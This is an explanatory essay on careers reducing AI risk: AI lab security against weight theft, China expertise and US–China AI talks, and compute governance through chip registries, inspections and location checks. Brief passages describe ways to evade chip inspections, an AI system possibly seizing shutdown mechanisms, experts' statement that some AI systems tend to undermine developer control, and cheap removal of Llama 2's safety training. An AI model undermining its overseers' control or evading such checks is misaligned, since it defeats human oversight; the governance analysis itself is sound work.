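Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became capable enough. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, citing RAND's conclusion about SL5. It now also publishes risk reports, the first of which describes notable security controls. This is more informative than a promise alone, although describing the company's defences in full would help thieves.

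There is less evidence about the industry as a whole. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. The speaker acknowledged that companies don't state this publicly. If the estimate is right, a typical leading company could stop many professional hackers but should not expect to stop a government determined to steal its model.

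The SL5 Task Force is developing prototypes that might turn RAND's highest security level into a standard companies can adopt. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that companies' security teams want stronger protection but are trying not to slow down development. They may manage both at the lower levels, but RAND expects SL4 to require significant sacrifices in productivity, so at some point a company will have to decide how much speed to give up.

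Publicly known cases show that AI models leak and that rich technology companies can lose valuable secrets, but not how often governments steal AI models. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. It also described Operation Aurora, in which attackers used targeted phishing to steal trade secrets from Google and other American companies.

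Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The absence of known thefts is therefore only weak evidence that a company is secure. But it isn't evidence of secret thefts either, so outsiders have to rely heavily on expert judgement.

### Security for show, and security for one company

A specialist may get a job at the right company and still achieve very little. Bloomfield warned that many organisations employ security staff mainly to satisfy regulators and customers. Staff who follow rules without caring whether the rules work produce what people in the field call security theatre. It is not unusual for professionals to realise that they are hardly making their employer any safer.

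This is a reason to choose an employer carefully. Drawing on some of RAND's SL4 measures, candidates can ask whether the security team has the authority to refuse to compromise on security when other departments object, and whether the company regularly tries to steal its own weights to test its defences. The results of a serious theft attempt are harder to fake than compliance forms, which a company can fill in without being secure.

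A more fundamental objection is that security staff protect their employer's profits and its lead over competitors, whether or not these are good for the world. Bloomfield answered that preventing attacks generally makes the world safer even when the organisation's value is unclear, because much of the harm falls on other people, such as customers whose private information hackers steal.

The case for preventing theft is convincing for customer records but less so for model weights. Almost everyone would rather an AI company kept its model than lost it to terrorists. If the thief is a rival company or another government, people will disagree about who is more dangerous, and some will think it is worse for one company to have no serious competitors. 80,000 Hours warns that whoever controls a secure and obedient AI system could use it to seize power on a global scale. Better security wouldn't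 prevent this, and might make it easier by stopping anyone else from catching up. Partly for this reason, 80,000 Hours also wants security specialists to help enforce rules on AI companies and governments.

Good security could speed up the development of dangerous AI. 80,000 Hours' podcast compilation *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) includes a discussion with Nick Joseph of Anthropic about whether current information security makes it impossible to train AGI responsibly. If a company would wait until its security was good enough, a specialist who improves the security also shortens the wait. If the company would go ahead anyway, the specialist makes a dangerous project safer without speeding it up. The case for helping AI companies with security is therefore stronger the less seriously they take their promises to wait.

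## Why would expertise on China reduce catastrophic risk?

Security engineers can make an AI company's model harder to steal, but they can't stop another country from building its own. If China and the United States both build dangerous systems, somebody has to persuade both to be careful, and the advisers think people who understand China could help. Todd and Tse also had several other dangers in mind when they first recommended the path in 2018.

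In their guide for 80,000 Hours, Todd and Tse argued that China would play a large part in almost every problem effective altruists cared about. It had nearly a fifth of the world's people, so it would matter in any pandemic. It had nuclear weapons and was North Korea's largest trading partner. It ate about a quarter of the world's meat, which made it important to anyone who wanted to end factory farming. In AI, they ranked China third behind the United States and Britain, and thought Britain was in contention only because DeepMind was based in London.

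A country's importance to a problem doesn't guarantee useful work for one more foreign expert, but Todd and Tse thought there was plenty to do in China's case because Western organisations knew so little about it. In 2013, American universities had about 61,000 students of Chinese and 198,000 students of French. Todd had studied history at school for 13 years without a module on China. Student numbers exaggerate the shortage because they leave out people in Western countries who grew up speaking Chinese. But Todd and Tse were most concerned about the shortage of people who understood both China and effective altruism.

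The path suited people who were stronger in the humanities because much of the work was interpretation. A Western organisation that proposes a joint project needs to know how its message will sound to a Chinese official, which depends far more on history and current politics than on mathematics. The path still suits such people at American and British think tanks, but 80,000 Hours now reports that Chinese think tanks and universities working on AI policy typically prefer first degrees in computer science, AI or electronic engineering.

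Todd and Tse left out Russia and India mainly because they expected both to have less influence on new technology. Russia also had a much smaller economy and population than China and was growing far more slowly. Even so, they called expertise on both countries under-explored and thought it might be a very good choice for some people.

### From several problems to one

The 2022 review, which covers only AI, explains more precisely why coordination might fail. Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits no matter who provides it. A country that delays a powerful model in order to test it bears the whole burden of the delay but receives only part of the benefit. Being first also brings economic and military advantages, so competitors are tempted to neglect safety. 80,000 Hours points out that governments cooperated to protect the ozone layer,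 but expects cooperation on AI to be harder because so many governments want to be ahead.

Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to carry out careful tests. A country that tests loses 10 units, but its tests give each country a benefit of 8. If both test, each gains 16 and loses 10, for a net gain of 6. If only one tests, the other gains 8 and loses nothing. Whatever a country expects the other to do, it is 2 units better off skipping the tests, so both skip them and gain nothing. A China specialist couldn't solve this problem by helping the two sides understand each other better, because neither side has misunderstood anything.

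Now suppose the two countries sign an agreement to test, and that breaking it while the other side complies costs 3 units in lost trade. Cheating on a partner who complies now yields 5, less than the 6 from complying. Each country does best by complying if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to comply too. If American officials put China's chance of complying at 60 percent when it is really 80, their mistake makes the agreement collapse, and someone who understood China well enough to correct them could save it. If they put the chance at 80 percent when it was really 40, she could warn them not to rely on the agreement.

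Expertise on China is most valuable when both countries would keep an agreement if they trusted each other. Other people still have to design the penalties for violations and the means of checking compliance.

The review gives two reasons to expect distrust. Some scholars think conflict becomes more likely when a rising country becomes nearly as powerful as the dominant one, especially if the rising country dislikes the existing order. Others dispute both the theory and whether it fits China. The two governments also disagree about what makes power legitimate and how a state may use technology, which makes it harder for each to understand the other's point of view.

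### What Western observers got wrong

Misjudgements of this kind have already happened. In 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, Ding, then a PhD student studying Chinese AI policy, argued that many Westerners had mistaken China's 2017 AI plan for the start of its AI effort. The plan continued a long series of technology programmes. Chinese companies and local governments were already investing in AI, and Ding thought the central government might have been following them. Agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments each had their own strategies rather than a single national plan, and these sometimes conflicted with Beijing's.

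Ding also disputed the belief that China was winning. His index of data, hardware, research talent and commercial activity put China's AI capabilities at about half of America's. He found serious discussion of AI safety in China, including a book from the research institute of the technology company Tencent. The social credit system was mostly a low-tech collection of blacklists and credit scores, though many foreigners imagined it as an AI that scored every citizen.

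His account of the supposed race is the most relevant to the advisers' argument. Many Western observers took the 2017 plan as evidence that their countries had to catch up with China, while Chinese strategists at the time thought China was behind because the Obama administration had published three papers on AI in 2016.

Ding thought the Cold War was a poor comparison, partly because the superpowers could count each other's missiles. AI is spread across logistics, communications and factories, so no single count can show who is ahead. This makes it easier to misjudge who is ahead, and people with expertise on China can help reduce those errors.

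Ding's index predates today's models, so it doesn't measure the current gap. But his corrections show that one person who reads Chinese sources carefully can find important mistakes in what outsiders believe. It is much harder to know whether any official decided differently as a result. Ding also points out that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western AI news, while English speakers get much less translated from Chinese. His newsletter, *ChinAI*, is an attempt to reduce this imbalance.

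### A small chance of a large effect

The chance that all four of 80,000 Hours' conditions for a large impact hold depends heavily on how likely each one is. The probabilities below are invented. The last row assumes that success would be worth 1,000 units of good.

| Condition | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can influence a key decision | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| She pushes it the right way | 25% | 50% | 75% |
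| AI has major upsides or downsides | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Coordination is possible but won't happen by itself | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| All four hold | 0.11% | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Expected good | 1.1 units | 18 units | 91 units |

Suppose she could do 10 units of good for certain in another job. On the middle estimates, the China path would be the better choice, with an expected value of 18 units, even though she would have about a 98% chance of failing. On the pessimistic estimates, it would be much worse than the other job. The optimistic expected value is 81 times the pessimistic one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. The value of success is also a guess. If it were 500 units instead of 1,000, the middle expected value would fall to 9 and the other job would be better.

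Multiplying the figures also assumes the conditions are independent, which they probably aren't. Governments that have seen AI do serious damage may be more willing to cooperate, so the third and fourth conditions could tend to hold together. But experienced diplomats would then take up the subject too, and a newcomer would find it harder to have a say in decisions.

Sending more people helps only up to a point. The first two conditions depend on the person, but the last two depend on the world and are the same for everyone on the path. Using the middle figures, there is an 18 percent chance that the last two hold and a specialist could succeed. If specialists' chances of meeting the first two are independent, fifty specialists would raise the probability that at least one succeeds from 1.8 percent to almost 18 percent, but even a thousand could not raise it above 18 percent.

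Nobody knows any of these quantities, so two sensible people can read the same review and reach opposite conclusions. Someone considering the path needs her own reason to think she would be better placed than most.

### Why not promote effective altruism in China?

Although Chinese attitudes to AI matter, 80,000 Hours advises against trying to spread effective altruism in China, mainly because first impressions are hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours made many mistakes in its early outreach in Britain and America, and many people came to think that it mainly recommended earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. The idea has persisted even though 80,000 Hours has denied it many times.

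A mistake in China could do more damage. The government censors what people can read and is often wary of private groups that try to organise change from below. If it blacklisted an organisation, that would be nearly impossible to undo.

The first attempts at translation were discouraging. The original Chinese term for "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign, and resembled the name of a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk" differs by a single character from the Chinese title of a computer game. English materials often urged readers to give to charities in Africa, but Chinese donors give abroad much less often. Todd and Tse thought people with a deep understanding of China would have to write materials from scratch, perhaps quoting the ancient philosopher Mozi on universal concern instead of the modern philosopher Peter Singer.

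One objection to this caution is that it delayed useful work. People learn to write good Chinese materials partly by testing them on Chinese readers, and a student in Beijing gets little help until a better translation appears. The guide also states a preference for Chinese citizens who have been significantly involved in effective altruism in the West before they take the path, which may exclude some of the people who know Chinese institutions best.

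It is hard to know how much harm the caution did. Chinese researchers took up AI safety anyway, which might mean that outreach was unnecessary or that it would have brought results sooner. The warning was about promoting a movement to the public, so quieter work was still possible. Translation advisers helped with the Chinese editions of *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*, two books that discuss the risks of AI, and readers can learn from them without having heard of effective altruism. This seems a better approach because a Chinese engineer can take safety seriously without joining a Western movement. The complaint would be much stronger if people had treated the warning as a reason to avoid all contact with Chinese researchers.

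### Doing harm, and losing access

In the table, a specialist who pushes a decision the wrong way achieves nothing, but she might well do damage. With the middle figures and an even chance of judging well, her expected contribution drops from 18 units to zero if bad judgement does as much harm as good judgement does good. She would then have to be right about 64 percent of the time to match the safe job.

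The risk that one person's mistake will set back the whole field grows with the number of people who could make it. Suppose ten specialists each consider publishing a document that would embarrass Chinese officials and end a useful conversation. If each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them will, and the others can't undo it. This is why 80,000 Hours tells people to build a network, consult it, and avoid unilateral action even when it seems justified.

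Successful work can also cause harm, because a specialist who helps two governments reach a compromise on AI might make it easier for one of them to use the technology for surveillance or war. National security think tanks present a different problem, since policymakers often ask them how to gain an advantage over China. 80,000 Hours thinks research groups with a longer-term focus give specialists more freedom to look for arrangements that would benefit both countries, but it doesn't know how many China specialists these groups can employ.

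Todd and Tse thought that a general understanding of Chinese language and culture probably required at least a year in the country, but people have told 80,000 Hours that a background in China, possibly even a visit, could exclude someone from some Western government jobs. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology has suggested that a long stay, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make an American security clearance harder to get.

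The rule is not absolute. The US Boren Awards, which pay for future government employees to study languages and cultures abroad, list China among their preferred countries. 80,000 Hours thinks someone who worked in China for a foreign news organisation would probably have less trouble than someone who worked for a body linked to the Chinese government. 80,000 Hours is unsure how much spending time in China harms a career overall, and suggests asking people inside the relevant organisations before moving.

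Chinese rules and sanctions can also limit people's careers. Studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify Chinese citizens from some public jobs, including certain police posts. In March 2021, China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country. An analyst can therefore lose access to China because of her employer, regardless of what she has written.

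Some of the Chinese organisations that a safety researcher might want to join, including Huawei and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are under American trade restrictions. A job there could rule out later work with American partners. People may need to choose early between advising the American government and improving safety inside a Chinese laboratory, because experience that helps with one can disqualify them from the other.

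### Is anyone in China interested?

Accepting all these drawbacks would be pointless if China had no interest in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' broad guide still states that no Chinese organisation explicitly works on long-term AI safety, but the newer review lists several that come close. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a laboratory at Peking University publish research on the safety of advanced models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence promotes international cooperation through its conferences, and in 2024 a group of leading institutions formed the China AI Development and Safety Association.

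Most Chinese think tanks and university departments have some connection with the government. For example, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is the honorary dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. 80,000 Hours thinks such connections let researchers inform policy more directly than many of their American and British counterparts can. The connections also make citizenship matter more, so a foreigner will usually find it easier to work on coordination from outside.

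Since 2023, the Chinese government has also required companies that offer generative AI to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. Its 2025 "AI governance framework 2.0" acknowledges the risk of losing human control of AI and a greater chance that someone will misuse chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. At an international dialogue in Shanghai the same year, leading Chinese scientists and governance experts agreed that some AI systems already show an ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control.

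The 2023 rules bind companies, but a government can want secure AI at home without wanting to coordinate with anyone. The framework shows that officials are willing to discuss loss of control openly, which should make it easier for a foreign analyst to raise the subject. The Shanghai statement came from people who chose to attend a meeting about AI safety, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. 80,000 Hours concludes that the problem is "somewhat tractable" but is highly uncertain how far anyone can increase coordination.

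### The talks of autumn 2026

The two governments have since provided better evidence. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Xi Jinping then visited Washington. According to the official Chinese account, reprinted in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he told Donald Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that humans should keep control of AI.

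On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

It is unclear whether officials held that round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as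 still to come, and noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. A Taiwanese account, UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, gives Xi's remarks on AI and lists the officials who attended, but mentions no separate session of the dialogue. The working-level talks remain unconfirmed. The governments may have counted the summit as the November round, or officials may have met without announcing it.

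The results are just as unclear. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or how they would apply. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported from the summit that when a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work.

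The two governments may not have described the same promise. In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes in English, Xi called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, whereas Bessent mentioned human control only in military operations. If an AI system picked a hundred targets and an officer approved the whole list in ten seconds, one government could say that a human was involved and the other that no human was in control. A specialist who compared the two versions could point out the difference before an incident led to a dispute over it.

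These talks make the fourth condition, that coordination is possible, more likely to hold, but they also make it more likely that some coordination will happen without longtermists' help. They also show how hard it is to plan for the first condition. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent leads US relations with China and created the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. An analyst who spent the years after 2018 getting to know defence officials and AI researchers might now find that she needed to know tariff negotiators instead.

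## What can a specialist in AI chips do about AI risk?

In 2020, 80,000 Hours expected people who understand chips to find some way to help with AI, but couldn't say exactly how. Danny Hernandez, who measured AI progress at OpenAI, had made much the same case a month earlier in an interview with Arden Koehler for 80,000 Hours (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, 2020). He said that if AI turns out to be influential, the hardware behind it may be too. He called this a "very abstract argument" and thought it would be hard to do much better.

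This argument is too general to support much. It applies equally well to electricity, which every data centre needs, but 80,000 Hours didn't put power engineering on its list. It also doesn't show whether the influence would be good or bad.

Hernandez gave some examples. Someone senior at a chip company might persuade it to sign a "windfall clause", a promise to share its profits widely if AI made it extraordinarily rich. Others could work on secure hardware, because a flaw in a processor undermines all the software that runs on it. Koehler pointed out that companies already had commercial reasons to make their chips secure, and Hernandez agreed.

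She also worried that anyone who became important enough to win a windfall clause would probably have spent years speeding up AI hardware, which would leave less time to make AI safe. Hernandez replied that a similar objection would rule out most AI research, and that the world was nowhere near being able to coordinate a slowdown. Neither point shows that the work does any good. An engineer whom a chip company could easily replace does little harm by working there, but for the same reason she probably does little good until she moves to a job where she is harder to replace.

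His suggestion about policy was more promising. He had not yet seen someone with experience building chips work in policy, and guessed that such a person could eventually be very useful.

### Why chips are easier to govern than software

By 2023, 80,000 Hours had explained that anyone building a leading AI model needed to obtain thousands of recent AI chips. General-purpose processors were far too slow for training, and older AI chips used so much electricity that they raised the total cost at least tenfold.

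*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of why this helps regulators. It compares compute with the other inputs to an AI model, using ratings based on the researchers' own judgement.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability: can outsiders see it? | High | Low | Low | Medium |
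| Quantifiability: can someone measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration: do only a few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

A large cluster of AI chips is hard to hide because it uses so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sastry and colleagues also rate compute above the other three inputs to AI for excludability, or how easily someone can deny others its use. Whoever holds the chips can disconnect an unwanted user, whereas anyone who downloads a published algorithm can copy it almost for free. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed, which they can't do with researchers' talent.

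Chips differ from electricity most clearly in their supply chain. In early 2024, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips. To print their circuits, it relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made. ASML's technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access can't quickly replace it.

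Rules about AI chips could also leave almost all users of other chips unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 chips overall.

Despite the high ratings, a regulator may be unable to see what matters. For example, a satellite image may show a data centre, but not whether it is training a dangerous model or running an online shop.

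### Forecasting progress from chips

Forecasters can start with the amount of computation developers use to train their models. According to Sastry and colleagues, this amount doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023, while the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more.

If both trends continue, training computation will grow 16-fold every two years while the cost of each calculation halves, so the total cost will grow eightfold. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost $800 million in two years, $6.4 billion in four and $51 billion in six. Eventually a shortage of money, chips or electricity would slow the trend. Someone who knows how quickly manufacturers can expand can better estimate when that will happen, which is why Hernandez most wanted forecasts from people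 who had built chips.

The next step is to estimate what the extra computation will achieve. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance on the task it trains on, such as predicting the next word. These laws are much less reliable for predicting particular abilities. A forecaster may know how much better a model will get at predicting text but not whether it will be able to plan a cyberattack.

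This still gives governments some useful warning. They can work out which companies or countries will have enough chips to build a leading model in two years' time, and start writing rules or hiring inspectors before the model exists.

### Following chips from the factory

A specialist can also trace who designs, manufactures, buys and resells AI chips. This knowledge could help build an international chip registry, which Sastry and colleagues propose to help governments see who can build advanced AI. The registry would be easiest to start at the factory, because few companies make the chips, and it would then record each sale.

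A chip registry becomes less reliable when it misses resales. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors openly selling restricted H100s at a market in Shenzhen, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence that anyone is diverting AI chips. A registry might list the chips sold in Shenzhen under a legitimate buyer in another country. Someone who understands the chip trade could estimate how many chips are missing and where the records went wrong.

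### Checking what the chips have trained

Even a perfect registry would not show what anyone did with their chips. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to find out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model. In his system, a chip owner wants to prove to an inspector from a government or international body that it has followed the rules.

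1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the piece of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The owner stores the copy, while the chip or a trusted server keeps a "hash", a short code that works like a fingerprint of it.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
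4. The owner shows which training run produced each hash, and the inspectors check whether that run broke a rule.

The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could load a harmless model just beforehand. The hash lets inspectors check that the owner has produced the right copy, but it does not reveal the weights.

Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose there are 10 million AI chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100, and a rule limits training runs to 10^25 operations, about half the estimated figure for GPT-4. Someone reaches the limit and keeps training on about 1,300 chips for another 30 days. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those chips will have made at least one in that time. Roughly one chip in 8,000 worldwide then holds evidence, and inspectors who check 19,000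 chips a month have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

That comes to about 232,000 checks a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000, so 232 inspectors could be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Under his calculation, the checks are guaranteed to detect a run only if it reaches twice the limit, because copies made before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation.

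An owner could try to evade the system. It could use older chips, since companies had sold hundreds of thousands by 2023 and many lacked the necessary security features. Several companies could each contribute a few chips to one illegal training run, so inspectors would have to treat them all as a single owner. An owner might also claim that its chips were doing climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such work from AI training, and would exempt some chips until somebody found one. Tampering is riskier, because a skilled attacker with a chip in hand can defeat its protections but usually has to damage it in ways an inspector would notice.

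Checking the owner's records is an unsolved problem too. Inspectors can't repeat every training run, because that would cost as much as the original runs and might not give exactly the same results. Shavit presents his design as a list of problems for engineers to solve, and many of them require detailed knowledge of chips. For example, the built-in software has to find the weights in a chip's memory, even though different training programs store them in different places. Nvidia has set some precedent for controlling chips this way by using built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors.

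Monitoring could also invade people's privacy. Shavit leaves out personal computers because policing them would mean watching what individuals do at home. But many organisations rent space in large data centres, and their work may involve medical records or trade secrets. A regulator that collected details of every large training run would be an attractive target for thieves. Sastry and colleagues suggest that new technology might let a regulator learn only whether a company had complied. Engineers who could make that work would remove much of the privacy objection and give companies less reason to resist inspections.

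### Chips that enforce rules

Engineers could also design chips that enforce rules automatically. They might limit how many other chips each chip can communicate with at full speed, so that nobody could combine thousands of them to train a large model. A chip might need a digital licence that a regulator renews, and slow down or stop when the licence expires. Or a very large training run might start only after several parties had approved it, much as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to unlock them.

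In 2024, Sastry and colleagues called these ideas "highly speculative" and said nobody had shown they would work. They also warned about the power such mechanisms would create. An official who can withhold a licence can shut down a political opponent's computers as well as a reckless developer's, and a hacker or an AI system that took control of the mechanism could do the same. Requiring several approvals makes abuse by one party harder, but lets any one approver block useful work. For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues would consider remote shutdown only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

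A chip that only reports its location gives the regulator much less power. *Chip Wall* (Shao 2026) divides the methods of locating a chip into asset-reported, topology-based and delay-based. In a delay-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server in Singapore in under 26 milliseconds.

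A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so he can't make a distant chip seem nearby. To cheat, he would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device close to the server. Honest owners may have more trouble, because a slow network can make their chips seem further away than they are. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey's May 2026 commentary for the Heritage Foundation, reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. A demonstration shows that the method can work, but not how many false alarms it would produce across millions of chips.

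Opponents think a tracking feature could make chips less secure. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the idea to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the proposed law prohibits kill switches. However, the passage it quotes only says that the law shouldn't be interpreted as requiring them, which doesn't stop a company from adding one. The Clipper comparison is also imperfect, because a chip can answer a location request without letting anyone read the owner's data. Hardware security specialists can assess whether a particular design is safe.

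### How much of this is law?

In October 2023, President Biden made an early attempt to regulate AI through compute. His executive order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Location checks have since come close to becoming law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would originally have required them for the chips it covered within 180 days of enactment. A House committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The revised bill allows a year and lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" visits to the buyer's site (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who has no legal training,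 sensibly argues that inspections should be random, since an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand.

In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass. Nvidia had just announced it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

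The debate over this bill is good evidence that governments need independent chip experts. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could track the chips, as Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked for confirmation. An engineer with no stake in chip sales could have tested the claim and published the results.

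That engineer would probably have learned her trade in the industry and may be reluctant to leave. 80,000 Hours suggests that people make it easier to move to a lower-paid job by saving more than usual, donating everything above a chosen income, and spending time with others who share their values. This may help someone who already intends to leave, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy job will be available.

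A US Commerce Department export control based on computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and it applies to linked data centres as well as single ones.

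The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as ones that suggest products to online shoppers. An official may therefore have to decide whether a data centre is really running a recommender or training a language model on the same chips. This is close to the problem Shavit could not solve.

Both measures are mainly meant to keep chips away from particular countries. A company in an approved location could comply fully and still train a dangerous model, so location tracking alone does little to prevent reckless AI development at home. Engineers who work on these measures may still gain experience that would help with safety rules later.

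### What if developers need fewer chips?

Any limit based on computing power weakens as developers learn to get the same results with less computation. At the time of Hernandez's interview, developers of the largest models were using about 300,000 times as much computation as in 2012, and better algorithms had made training about 25 times as efficient on the same tasks. Algorithms had contributed less than computation, but enough to matter for a rule with a fixed limit.

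At the rule's limit of 750 chips, H100s running at 30 percent of their maximum speed would need almost three years to perform the estimated 2×10^25 operations used to train GPT-4. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better techniques halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until the rule took effect, the same 750 chips could train a model as capable as GPT-4 in about three weeks.

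Better algorithms would also make Shavit's inspections more expensive. To keep catching models of the same ability, regulators would have to halve the limit every eight months, and each halving would roughly double the number of chips they have to check. After four years, they would need nearly 15,000 inspectors instead of 232.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need enormous numbers of chips as long as extra computation keeps improving them. Better algorithms help everyone, so a company with 100,000 chips stays ahead of one with 750. Regulators could raise the limit as the leading models grow, and watch only the few companies that can build something new.

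Monitoring the largest training runs works well if the greatest danger always comes from the newest models, but less well if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a biological weapon. Suppose a model first reaches that level with 10^26 operations, and regulators monitor every run above 10^25. If the computation needed to reach a given level halves about every eight months, developers could build an equally capable model below the limit about 27 months later. Chip rules would then have given people a little over two years to prepare defences, or less if someone stole or published the first model.

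Some dangerous models may never need many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, took less than 10^23 operations to train, a hundredth of the figure for models like GPT-4. Biden's order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, but small projects are much harder to find. Making an existing model more dangerous can also be cheap. Researchers used a single graphics processor and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights anyone could download.

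## Can restricting chips be combined with cooperating with China?

80,000 Hours hopes that people with China expertise will help the US and China trust each other on AI. People on the other two paths learn skills that Americans use to hold China back. Officials need chip experts' help to decide which chips China may buy, and security engineers try to stop foreign governments, including China's, from stealing models. A chip expert could therefore tell an American official how to close a loophole in the export rules, while a China specialist warns that closing it that week would spoil a summit.

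Restricting chips conflicts with cooperation more than information security does. Chinese officials can reasonably see a ban on chip sales as hostile because it takes something away from lawful customers, whereas a company that secures its model only denies China access it had no right to.

### What the United States restricts

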